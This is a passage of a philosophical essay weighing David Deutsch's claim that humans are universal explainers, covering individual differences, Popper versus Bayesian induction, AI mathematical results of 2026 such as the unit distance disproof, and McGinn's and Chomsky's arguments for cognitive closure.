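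The last step doesn't follow. Even if the same limit applies to every program, the human program may not have reached it. All books use the same alphabet, but that doesn't mean no book could be better than the best one so far. Universality therefore supports premise 2 only as a claim about capacity. The stronger claim, that humans already have the right program or can always create it, needs separate support.

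### Differences between people

People differ greatly in what they understand, which is a problem for the view that the ability to explain is all or nothing. On that view, anyone who can explain some things must be able to explain everything. But if some healthy people can explain many things and yet could never understand quantum theory, then limited explainers exist, and the cleverest humans might be among them.

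Patel had this problem in mind when he cited the literacy survey, and he also asked whether a village idiot could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that such poor literacy was too common to be a matter of hardware, so it had to be software, by which he meant people's ideas and what they want. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's work and says he would like to speak Mandarin. According to Deutsch, Hall's brain is capable of learning it, but he never will because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process. Some of Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn a new language until they had to emigrate, and then they learned one quickly.

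Deutsch added that in a culture where most good jobs required Mandarin, Hall would end up in low-level work. Observers might then conclude that he wasn't smart enough for anything better. History gives this reply some support. For thousands of years only a small minority could read, and in many countries nearly everybody now can, though nobody supposes that brains have changed much. People who read perfectly well in another language may also score low on a survey of English literacy.

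But Mandarin is an easy case for Deutsch. Hundreds of millions of people speak it, including many who do badly at school, so there was never much doubt that an ordinary brain can learn it. We don't have the same evidence for quantum computing, because no society has ever existed in which nearly everyone understood it.

Patel then turned to identical twins who grew up in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and said this was about as close as one person's scores on two different days. Shared genes, and so similar hardware, would explain the match. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers cannot control for every cause. Perhaps, he suggested, IQ depends on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and adults unknowingly respond to some feature that identical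 twins share. Patel found it odd that researchers had never identified this feature if parents in different families reliably responded to it.

This is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard, because the crucial age could just as well be two or seven, and the feature could be anything. But he offered it only to show that a correlation does not reveal its cause, and Pinker largely agrees with him on that point. Pinker told Walker that heritability measures how far the differences within a group of people correlate with their genetic differences. It doesn't show how the genes produce the effect, or provide any information about a single person's intelligence.

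Pinker also suggested a more plausible route from genes to ability. Genes may incline some children to spend time in libraries and stay in school, and the books and schooling then make them cleverer. This would fit the finding that intelligence becomes more heritable as people get older and choose more of their own surroundings. It would also partly support Deutsch's view, because people's interests would be among the causes of their test scores, although genes would influence those interests. Deutsch accepts that software can be genetic in origin but adds that people can still change it.

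When Walker asked whether heritability would constrain the idea of universal explainers, Deutsch said, "It would if it was true." He may have conceded too much, because even if genes affected IQ entirely through the brain, the differences could be in speed, memory and skill, which may vary between minds that can understand the same things. A literacy survey is limited as evidence for a similar reason, since it measures what people can do now and not what they could eventually learn.

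Better evidence against Deutsch would come from healthy adults who studied some idea for years, with good teachers and as much paper as they liked, and never grasped it. The evidence would be even stronger if brain scans taken beforehand had predicted who would fail. Researchers would also need a sign of motivation that didn't depend on the result, such as a job the learner would lose by failing. The main evidence that Hall doesn't want to learn Mandarin enough is that he hasn't learned it. If every failure counts as a lack of desire, Deutsch's theory is as easy to repair as the story about Demeter.

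Deutsch's remark about his relatives suggests a fair test, which is whether people catch up when their circumstances change. If nearly all of them did, that would be good evidence that people differ mostly in their ideas and wants. But it would apply only to things that some human already understands. Testing conclusion A would require an explanation that no human understands, and no human could produce one.

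An AI might provide indirect evidence. Suppose it built working devices but failed, after decades of trying, to teach the best scientists why the devices worked. Most people would conclude that the explanation was beyond human minds. Deutsch could still answer that the scientists needed more time, and nobody could prove him wrong, because conclusion A is about what humans could understand given unlimited time.

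## Whether guessing and criticism is the only way to create knowledge

Premise 3 has to rule out a better kind of program than ours. The premise is that there is only one method of creating knowledge, Popper's conjecture and criticism, and that humans already have it. Popper's argument for this method starts from the much older problem of induction.

### Popper's answer to Hume

People who have seen a thousand white swans and no black ones tend to conclude that all swans are white. Philosophers call this kind of inference *induction*. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies it, since the next swan might be black. The fact that nature has been regular so far doesn't justify it, because inferring that nature will be regular tomorrow is also induction. Hume concluded that such inferences rest on habit.

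Popper replied in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that science can do without induction. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white by ordinary deductive logic, though no number of white swans could prove it. Scientists may therefore guess at a theory for any reason, work out what it forbids, and look for that. Popper called a theory that survives severe tests *corroborated*, meaning that it has done well so far, not that it is probably true. He also denied that observation comes first, because observers need some idea of what to look for. When he once told a class of physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, they asked what he wanted them to observe.

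Refutation is less straightforward in practice, because scientists can't work out by logic alone which assumption to give up when a prediction fails. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unseen planet, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

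Critics also ask why anyone should rely on a corroborated theory tomorrow if corroboration is only a record of how the theory did in past tests. Deutsch answers that a theory in which bridges stop holding up tomorrow adds an unexplained exception, which makes it a worse explanation than the ordinary theory. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer avoids induction or is itself a form of it.

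### Campbell's extension to evolution

In a 1960 paper, the American psychologist Donald Campbell gave a similar account of every process that increases knowledge. He called it blind variation and selective retention. Such a process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of keeping those selected. In biological evolution these are mutation, survival and inheritance. Campbell found the same pattern in animals learning to escape from a box by trial and error, and in scientists trying out hypotheses.

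He used "blind" to mean that whatever produces the variations doesn't already know which of them will work, not that it produces them at random. If it did know, it would already have the knowledge and would gain nothing.

People seldom seem to search blindly. Someone who wants to leave a room, for example, looks for the door instead of feeling along the walls. Campbell replied that eyesight is a shortcut that evolution produced through earlier blind variation and selection, and that such shortcuts contain knowledge about the world. Any directed search therefore relies on knowledge that had to be created earlier.

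Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge. Genes contain the knowledge of how to build an eye, but not an explanation of how eyes work. He makes the stronger claim that minds can create explanations only by conjecture and criticism. Roughly, he reasons that an explanation goes beyond the data, so the data cannot dictate it. A mind therefore has to guess, and can then only eliminate the bad guesses. This argument shows that any creative mind must produce ideas that its evidence doesn't force on it and select among them, but not how it produces them or how well.

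### The Bayesian alternative

Many philosophers and AI researchers prefer a different account, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. On this view a rational person believes each hypothesis to some degree between 0 and 1, and changes those degrees by a fixed rule when evidence arrives:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of hypothesis H before taking the evidence E into account. P(E|H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E. P(H|E) is the new probability of H after taking E into account.

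In Greek myth, Demeter's grief brings winter to the whole world at once. Suppose someone gives this myth a probability of 0.9 and the theory that the Earth's tilted axis causes the seasons a probability of 0.1. A traveller then reports that the far south has summer in January. Since travellers sometimes lie, the report has a probability of 0.99 if the axis theory is true and 0.01 if the myth is true. Its overall probability, P(E), is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.108, so the probability of the axis theory rises to 0.099 / 0.108, or about 92 per cent.

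In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to choose the priors. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards programs whose output doesn't match the data, then predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. If a K-bit program generates the data, the total prediction error, suitably measured, stays below a limit proportional to K however long the sequence runs. The method seems able to learn anything learnable without creativity, so if it worked in practice, it would be a serious objection to premise 3.

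Solomonoff induction doesn't give us another way to create knowledge, because no computer can carry it out. There is no general way to tell which programs will ever print anything, so a real machine has to guess which ones to try. Popperians make a similar complaint about Bayes' rule, which assigns probabilities only to hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. An ancient Greek who has never thought that the earth's axis might be tilted can't assign that idea any probability.

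Deutsch also thinks that what scientists try to increase in their theories isn't probability. In a short refutation of Bayesian philosophy of science that he published online in 2014, he considered the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. If that theory has probability q, its negation must have probability 1 − q. But "fusion does not power the sun" explains nothing, so it has none of what scientists are trying to increase. He also argued that because quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain much of what physicists understand about the world.

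Popper and the philosopher David Miller offered a more technical objection in 1983. When a die is thrown, learning that the result is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, which looks like inductive support. But Popper and Miller divided the hypothesis that the throw was a six into a part that follows from the evidence and a remainder, "if the throw was even, it was a six". The remainder is true if the throw is odd or a six, so its probability is initially 2/3. Learning that the throw was even lowers it to 1/3. They concluded that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it.

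The usual reply to Popper and Miller is that no one has to divide a hypothesis that way, and that a gambler who learns the die landed on an even number would be right to pay more for a bet on six. A Bayesian can reply to Deutsch's examples that we want theories both to explain a lot and to be true, and that a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how likely it is to work. I think the Bayesians have the better arguments here, but they mostly concede that Bayes' rule is a way to judge hypotheses and doesn't supply new ones.

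The two camps also agree more often than their disputes suggest. Suppose the Demeter myth is made so flexible that it would fit any of a thousand patterns of seasons equally well. It then gives the actual pattern a probability of only 1/1,000, while the tilted axis gives it a probability close to 1, so Bayes' rule favours the theory that Deutsch would call hard to vary. Both accounts need a supply of candidates and a way of choosing among them. If premise 3 means only that, the dispute does little to weaken it. But the same description fits mutation, Kepler's work and a list of all computer programs, so we can't learn much from it about how well any of them performs.

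### One method and unequal guessers

Suppose that exactly one of 2^40 possible theories (about 1.1 trillion) is right, and that testing each one takes a day. Someone who tries them in no particular order could need about three billion years. Someone with a feel for what right theories look like, who can pick out 2^20 (about a million) that include the right one, could test them all in under 2,900 years. Someone who can narrow them to 2^10 (about a thousand) that still include the right one would finish in less than three years.

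All three guess and criticise, and would eventually solve this problem, so they have the same range on it. But the blind searcher would have to test about a million theories a day to keep up with the second guesser, and each extra bit of good judgement halves the number of theories to test.

In his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses nearly the same arithmetic to measure how hard a proof is. He imagines giving experts a string of hints k bits long, from which they could reconstruct the proof in time t. Experts without the hints could try every possible string, so the difficulty is about 2^k + t. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, but it greatly helps people who are sure the conjecture is true.

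A feel for what is plausible can therefore also do harm. Someone who narrows the search to a million wrong theories will never find the right one, even with unlimited time, unless something makes them widen the search. Deutsch would say that people can criticise their habits of guessing along with everything else. They can, but the claim that they could always escape a bad habit is close to what conclusion A was supposed to establish.

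Deutsch has a good answer to the example as a whole. The second guesser's feel for theories is itself knowledge, which somebody created by earlier guessing and criticism, and the first guesser could learn it. Campbell's treatment of eyesight implies the same. But this answer defends only conclusion A. Two guessers who use the same method can still get very unequal results for as long as one has better judgement than the other. Learning takes time, and experts often can't put their judgement into a form that others can learn. A chess master, for example, can't teach someone a sense for promising moves in an afternoon.

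### Deutsch and Collins on current AI

Deutsch doesn't think that language models have the method at all. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his response to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed for a future model called GPT-8. Deutsch said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output, and that science begins when someone sees a problem. We know that people are general intelligences, he said, by telling their story. He seems not to have softened since. Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, a discussion series that the Oxford physicist Shivaji Sondhi directs, lists a session with Deutsch on 30 July 2026 under the title "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". (An LLM is a large language model.)

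It is unclear how premise 3 applies to the way engineers train these models. Engineers start with random numbers, compare the model's output with real text, and adjust every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One could call each setting of the numbers a conjecture and the error a criticism. But the adjustments are not blind in Campbell's sense, because a calculation determines their direction. Deutsch would presumably answer that training creates no explanations, so premise 3 doesn't apply to it. That answer doesn't cover what a trained model does when it works on a problem.

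The sociologist Harry Collins has a different reason for doubting that AI can do frontier science. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he distinguishes closed problems from open ones. In a closed problem, such as chess, everyone agrees on the objects and the rules. Collins grants that computers can make discoveries on closed problems, including some that humans lack the endurance and speed to make. He puts protein folding in this class and calls such work "hypernormal" science. In open problems, scientists still have to settle what to look for and what counts as a result.

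His example is BACON, a 1980s program that people credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that its data already fitted the laws. Kepler himself had more to do, as Aryal (2026) recounts in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. He inherited decades of observations from Tycho Brahe, but to make sense of Mars he had to measure from the position of the true sun instead of the imaginary, steadily moving sun that astronomers had long used.

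Collins holds that people learn to make such decisions by living among other scientists and absorbing the group's knowledge, and that groups, rather than individuals, invent new language for new problems. This explains why a model trained on finished papers might miss something. It is a weaker argument about what AI could ever do, since an AI might spend years taking part in a laboratory's daily arguments. It is also awkward for anyone defending Deutsch, because if intelligence belongs to groups, a person alone is not a universal explainer either.

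### The mathematics of 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero. The version of the proof that Alon and colleagues worked out gives an ε of only about 6 × 10^-38, but any positive ε refutes the conjecture.

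Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, the whole numbers together with the square root of −1. Mathematicians who tried to generalise it naturally picked another number system, kept it fixed, and took more and more points from it. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, explained that someone taking the natural approach would see no sign that changing the number system would help. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the complexity grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

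The record of the model's reasoning looks much like conjecture and criticism. Arul Shankar, who read it, reports that the model ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical when it reached the crucial idea. One passage describes an inconvenient feature of the problem as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood, who was more reserved, believes that a team with the same expertise would have found the counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody had any particular reason to assemble one. In terms of the search example, the experts could have searched the right region but didn't choose it.

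Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn otherwise, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But on 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21 per cent. It also notes that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made no headway on roughly nine in ten.

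Some critics say that language models only remix what people have written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that two of the October solutions used his favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He thought the two problems could hardly be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The model did remix Sauer's work, but he had not used the trick in either way himself, and he notes that mathematicians are also said to apply a few tricks again and again. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also credits the October papers with clever new ideas that people could build on.

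On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with the company's Claude models, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, and called this unprecedented in the history of science.

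### Proofs and explanations

A proof can establish that something is true without explaining, in Deutsch's sense, why it is true, as the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed it the next day. Nobody has read it through, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight.

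That is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way. The proof may also still contain an explanation. Alpöge expects most of its 17 million lines to turn out to be unnecessary, so there may be an illuminating idea somewhere in them.

Aryal offers indirect evidence about the October proofs. He compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Lean's main library, which people built over years. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. The library achieves 73 per cent of the shortening available, and the AI proofs achieve 31 per cent. Intermediate claims make the proof longer in 40 per cent of the AI proofs, compared with 13 per cent of those in the library. A person who understands why an argument works will usually spot the recurring piece, so these figures suggest that the AI proofs are less well organised around ideas. However, the figures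 measure only the code, and a badly written proof may still contain a good idea.

The unit distance result comes closer to an explanation. The proof is a complete argument that specialists can follow in a few pages, and it shows why the grid is not the best arrangement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, concluded that it had taught mathematicians something new about the subject. He said it revealed that number theory matters more to such questions than anyone had suspected, though it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

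These results mostly don't test the invention of new problems and concepts. People had stated all of these questions beforehand, and computers or experts could check the answers, which fits Collins's description of a closed problem fairly well. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) cites Turing's 1936 paper as a different kind of achievement. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk following rules could become a mathematical object. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and framing definitions too, but there is much less evidence for that than for its ability to solve problems.

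Defenders of premise 3 can interpret the models' mathematical results of 2026 in two ways. They can accept that the models guess and criticise, as Shankar's description suggests. In that case the models have used the human method to solve problems that the best human guessers had failed to solve for decades. Defenders can instead agree with Deutsch that the models create no explanations. This protects premise 3, but only because the premise is limited to explanatory knowledge. A system without such knowledge can still settle the Riemann hypothesis before the people who understand the question best.

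## Whether some truths are closed to human minds

Conjecture and criticism can only work on ideas that someone can form. If a true theory needs a concept that no human could acquire, no human will ever guess it. Deutsch's main rivals think such theories probably exist.

The philosopher Colin McGinn discusses *cognitive closure* in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys may be able to understand things that rats cannot, and humans may be able to understand things that monkeys cannot. Electrons are real even though no monkey has the concept of one, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be able to understand everything that is real.

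The linguist Noam Chomsky had already distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which will always elude them. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, wrote of "epistemic boundedness". In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, he summarized McGinn's claim that we are either not smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness or "smart in the wrong way", but left open whether it was true. Martin Rees takes a similar view of physics. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Martin Rees* that there was no particular reason for human brains to evolve into a good match for the deepest aspects of reality.

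McGinn also distinguishes relative closure from absolute closure. A question is relatively closed if some minds can answer it and others can't. Elementary arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to humans. A question is absolutely closed if no possible mind could answer it. Absolute closure does not threaten conclusion A, that no mind could exceed humans in range, because humans and AIs would be equally unable to answer such a question. Deutsch's opponents need a question that is closed to humans but open to some other mind.

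### From rats to humans

Chomsky's favourite example is a maze in which a rat must turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, holds that no amount of training would teach them this one, because they lack the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment, though most people would probably agree with him.

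In Chomsky's general argument, genes largely fix the structure of every evolved mind. A structure that makes some thoughts possible makes others impossible, just as the genes that let us grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings. Human minds evolved too, so there are probably thoughts that humans can't have. Chomsky considers this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

Both sides accept that genes shape brains, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) objected in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* that the brain a person is born with is the wrong thing to compare. Language lets each human brain benefit from the work of all the others, and people today easily understand ideas that were unthinkable for the geniuses of their grandparents' generation. Those geniuses had the same kind of brain, so their brains were not what stopped them. Dennett called the argument for closure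 "pseudo-biological" because it ignores this difference between us and other species. His point shows that human thought can advance a long way without any change in the genes, but not that it could advance for ever.

The claim that whatever gives a mind its scope must also limit it is harder to assess. It is plausible for bodies, since legs built for sprinting would work poorly as wings. But computer chips and the ten digits also have fixed structures, and each has unlimited scope within its own domain. Deutsch thinks the same is true of the human mind.

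Chomsky replied to Deutsch that infinite is not the same as limitless. English has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include Greek, and the infinite set of whole numbers doesn't include all the real numbers, such as the square root of two. The point is correct, but neither example helps him much. An English speaker can say nearly everything that a Greek speaker can, if sometimes at greater length. Any notation has only as many finite expressions as there are whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no name in the notation. But this limit applies to every mind that thinks in finite strings of symbols, including any AI on a digital computer, so it gives no such mind an advantage over us.

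The remaining argument infers human limits from those of other animals. In Chomsky and Moro's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky asks, "Are we some kind of angels?" This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that humans are exempt. But a rat's limits are evidence of ours only if rats and humans are alike in the relevant respect, which Deutsch denies. Unlike a rat, a person with pencil and paper could get through any maze whose rule is a computer program, however strange the rule, as long as somebody supplied it. Any limit on humans would therefore have to be on finding such a rule or understanding why it holds, not on following it.

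### Language and extra hardware

Dennett raised another objection to the comparison with animals in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a hostile review of McGinn's book. He pointed out that a monkey understands neither the questions about electrons nor the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." Humans do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, which McGinn says they can never answer. Dennett wanted McGinn to give a real example of a creature that could definitely understand a question but never its answer.

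McGinn's paper gives only an imaginary example of a creature that can ask a question but can't find the answer. Suppose a creature can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume thought humans do. It could notice that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure and wonder why. It could never find the answer, because the answer involves molecules, which nobody perceives. The example shows that such a creature is conceivable, but not that any real creature is like this.

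Dennett also used Chomsky's and Fodor's own views against them. Both hold that a human can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Dennett asked why these wouldn't include the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. But people can recognize that a sentence is grammatical without understanding it. Anyone who speaks English can see that "the vacuum breaks the gauge symmetry" is well formed, but most people have no idea what it means. They could learn the concepts needed to understand that sentence, so the dispute is about whether there are other concepts that humans can't learn.

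Dennett's challenge is strong against McGinn, who claims that people already ask a question that has no answer they could understand. It has little force against Rees, who suspects that there are aspects of reality people aren't aware of. Those aspects wouldn't baffle people, just as electrons don't baffle the monkey.

Deutsch answers Rees differently. As he describes Rees's view to Patel, extraterrestrials might have hardware adapted to concepts beyond quantum mechanics, and no add-on could give us those concepts. Deutsch replies, as he did about love, that such hardware could only be another computer, so people could add it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alien tissue could do something no computer can. But a person who needs an implant to have a thought couldn't have had it before, and Rees already expects such thoughts to require "some post-human intellect". McGinn doesn't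 attribute the limit to a shortage of hardware either, and writes that much larger frontal lobes wouldn't help our descendants if they kept forming concepts in the same way.

### Three things "beyond us" can mean

The claim that a truth is beyond human minds can mean three things. It can mean that humans could never represent the truth, so that even a teacher who knew it could not explain it to them. If an AI could represent such a truth, conclusion A would be false. It can also mean that humans could never find the truth but would understand it if told, in which case an AI that knew it could tell them. Or it can mean that humans could state, test and use the truth without ever finding it intuitive, as physicists have done with some theories for a century.

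Quantum mechanics is the standard example of a theory that people use without finding it natural. Suppose a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits. Quantum theory assigns an amplitude, a number that may be negative, to each route an electron could take to a given spot on the far side. The probability that the electron lands there is the square of the total amplitude. If the amplitude is 0.1 through the left slit and −0.1 through the right, the probability is 0.01 when only one slit is open. When both are open, the amplitudes cancel and no electron lands there, so opening a second slit stops electrons from reaching the spot. A schoolchild can check the arithmetic, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who knew the theory as well as anyone, said that nobody understood quantum mechanics.

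In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) call a mind *representationally* closed to some part of the world if it could never produce a true theory of it, and *psychologically* closed to the theory if it could never grasp it intuitively. People can intuitively grasp a false theory, as astronomers did when they thought the sun circled the earth. People can also have a true theory without grasping it intuitively. Physicists predict the behaviour of particles accurately whether or not anyone can picture a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that intuition is irrelevant to whether a truth is open to us.

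Their definition of representational closure conflates finding a theory with representing it, since a person who couldn't produce a theory might still be able to learn it. Quantum mechanics is a favorable example for the view that people can understand any true theory. Physicists can predict what would happen if they moved a slit, spot a mistake in a calculation and design new experiments, so they understand a good deal even if the theory never feels natural. Deutsch thinks they can understand it fully, as a description of many parallel universes. It doesn't follow that people could do as much with every true theory.

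Some versions of string theory, a proposed unified theory of physics, describe a world of ten dimensions. Rees told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he worries the geometry may be too hard for humans to work through. A machine might do it and get the correct mass of the electron. Physicists would then have good reason to trust the theory, but they might never follow how it led to that number. This is worse than finding a theory strange, though people would still know what the theory predicted about the electron.

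His other example is less convincing. Rees accepts that a computer can compute anything computable, but adds in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014) that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". Anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set from its rule. The rule treats each point of a plane as a number c, starts at zero, and repeatedly squares the last result and adds c. The point belongs to the set if the results do not grow without limit. The boundary of the set is endlessly intricate, but people can look at it once a computer has drawn it, and mathematicians have proved a great deal about the set. The example therefore supports only the undisputed point that we are bad at working out consequences in our heads.

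Chomsky's historical evidence is also mostly about intuition. Seventeenth-century scientists thought that understanding a thing meant seeing how it worked as a machine, with parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, and Newton himself called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could accept it. According to Chomsky, scientists never overcame this difficulty, but gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for theories they could understand.

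SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) objects that the mystery of gravity lasted only until Einstein. In general relativity, matter bends the spacetime around it and the effects spread at the speed of light, so nothing acts at a distance. Bent spacetime is hardly the kind of machine Newton's contemporaries wanted, as Chomsky could reply, but physicists had still explained what Newton found absurd, using a concept that nobody in his time had. Finding something inconceivable is evidently poor evidence that it will stay inconceivable.

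### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how it produces consciousness, and he argues that humans cannot form the concept of P. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. People can also study the brain, but the senses present things arranged in space, and no such arrangement seems to explain why there is any experience. Nor can people infer P from what they observe. McGinn thinks that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we perceive, as when we think of molecules as very small objects, so explaining the physical facts about a brain will only ever require more physical concepts.

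Vlerick and Boudry reply that all this shows at most that the answer would never feel right. This is partly unfair, because McGinn considered that possibility and rejected it. He doubted that we would go on shaking our heads if God gave us P. He claims instead that we couldn't form the concept of P at all. But he does rely heavily on what we can imagine finding satisfactory, and his account of how people form concepts looks too narrow. For example, a quantum amplitude that cancels another isn't a small version of anything anybody has seen. McGinn himself concedes that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection. He suggests that a mind that thought about brains in that way might find the problem easy, but he doesn't explain why humans could never borrow enough from mathematics to do the same.

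Dennett thought the missing concepts had already begun to appear. McGinn had written that a solution would need a level of description between experience and brain tissue, and Dennett answered that cognitive scientists were developing one by describing the mind as software. Fodor admired that research but was less hopeful. He thought it had begun to explain how a material thing could reason, but had made no progress in explaining how one could feel pain.

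McGinn is confident that P exists, but Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for calling the problem insoluble for humans are incompatible with its having the kind of natural solution he believes in. Fodor asked what the difference is between having no explanation of consciousness and having one "that only God can understand". Fodor took human limits seriously, yet his complaint is much the same as the one Deutsch makes against Rees. One answer is that a mind that had the explanation could use it, for instance to build a conscious machine on purpose. People could then see that the machine behaved as predicted, even if they couldn't follow the reasons.

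### The missing example

Because experimenters understand prime numbers, they can show that rats can't grasp them. Nobody can do the same for humans, since a person who stated in full a thought that humans can't think would be thinking it.

McGinn calls long failure to solve a problem suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the problem is closed to us. Fodor remarked that pessimists generalise from the failures, while optimists recall hopeless problems that changed completely when somebody had a good idea. Vlerick and Boudry demand proof that a problem is closed to all possible future science, which no record of failure could supply. They also admit that they haven't shown human minds to be free of closure. McGinn predicted that readers would find his thesis incredible, and added that it would be hard to believe even if it were true. Dennett did find it incredible, but if McGinn is right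 about how hard it would be to believe, Dennett's disbelief isn't evidence against it.

More practically, Chomsky proposes studying the mind's innate equipment as biologists study an organ, and working out from its structure what it can't do. This needn't require anyone to think a thought that humans can't think. Cantor's proof shows that any notation leaves some real numbers without a name, and it doesn't have to name one to do so. A similar proof about people might show that some explanations are beyond them without identifying those explanations. But it would need an account of how humans form concepts that is as exact as Cantor's definition of a list, and nobody has one.

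Deutsch's side has the same difficulty in reverse. Every explanation that people have understood is, trivially, one that people can understand, so the list of successes would look just as impressive if there were others that people could never understand.

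## Whether the step from ape to human could happen only once

Deutsch's answer to the comparison with rats relies on the threshold version of his argument, which says that our ancestors gained the ability to create explanations in a single, final step. Researchers disagree about what that step was, and some doubt that there was one. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) wrote that what sets human thinking apart "remains poorly understood".

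### Candidates for the threshold

In 2002 Chomsky, Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion may be the only part of language unique to humans. Recursion means putting a thing inside another thing of the same kind. "Mary thinks that it is raining" contains the sentence "it is raining", and the whole can go inside "John doubts that", and so on without end. Recursion fits Deutsch's idea of a jump to universality well, because one small rule turns a finite number of words into an unlimited number of sentences. In practice people soon get lost, and most readers need a second look at "The letter the clerk the mayor hired lost arrived", which has only two levels of nesting.

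Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, chose a different ability: reasoning about relations between relations, such as seeing that a dog is to a kennel as a bird is to a nest. They see a sharp break here between human and animal minds, which Darwin thought differ only in degree. Lupyan (2008) replied in *Taking symbols for granted?*, where he asked whether the break comes from symbols outside the head, such as words. There is some evidence that it does, since chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better on problems about relations between relations than those that haven't.

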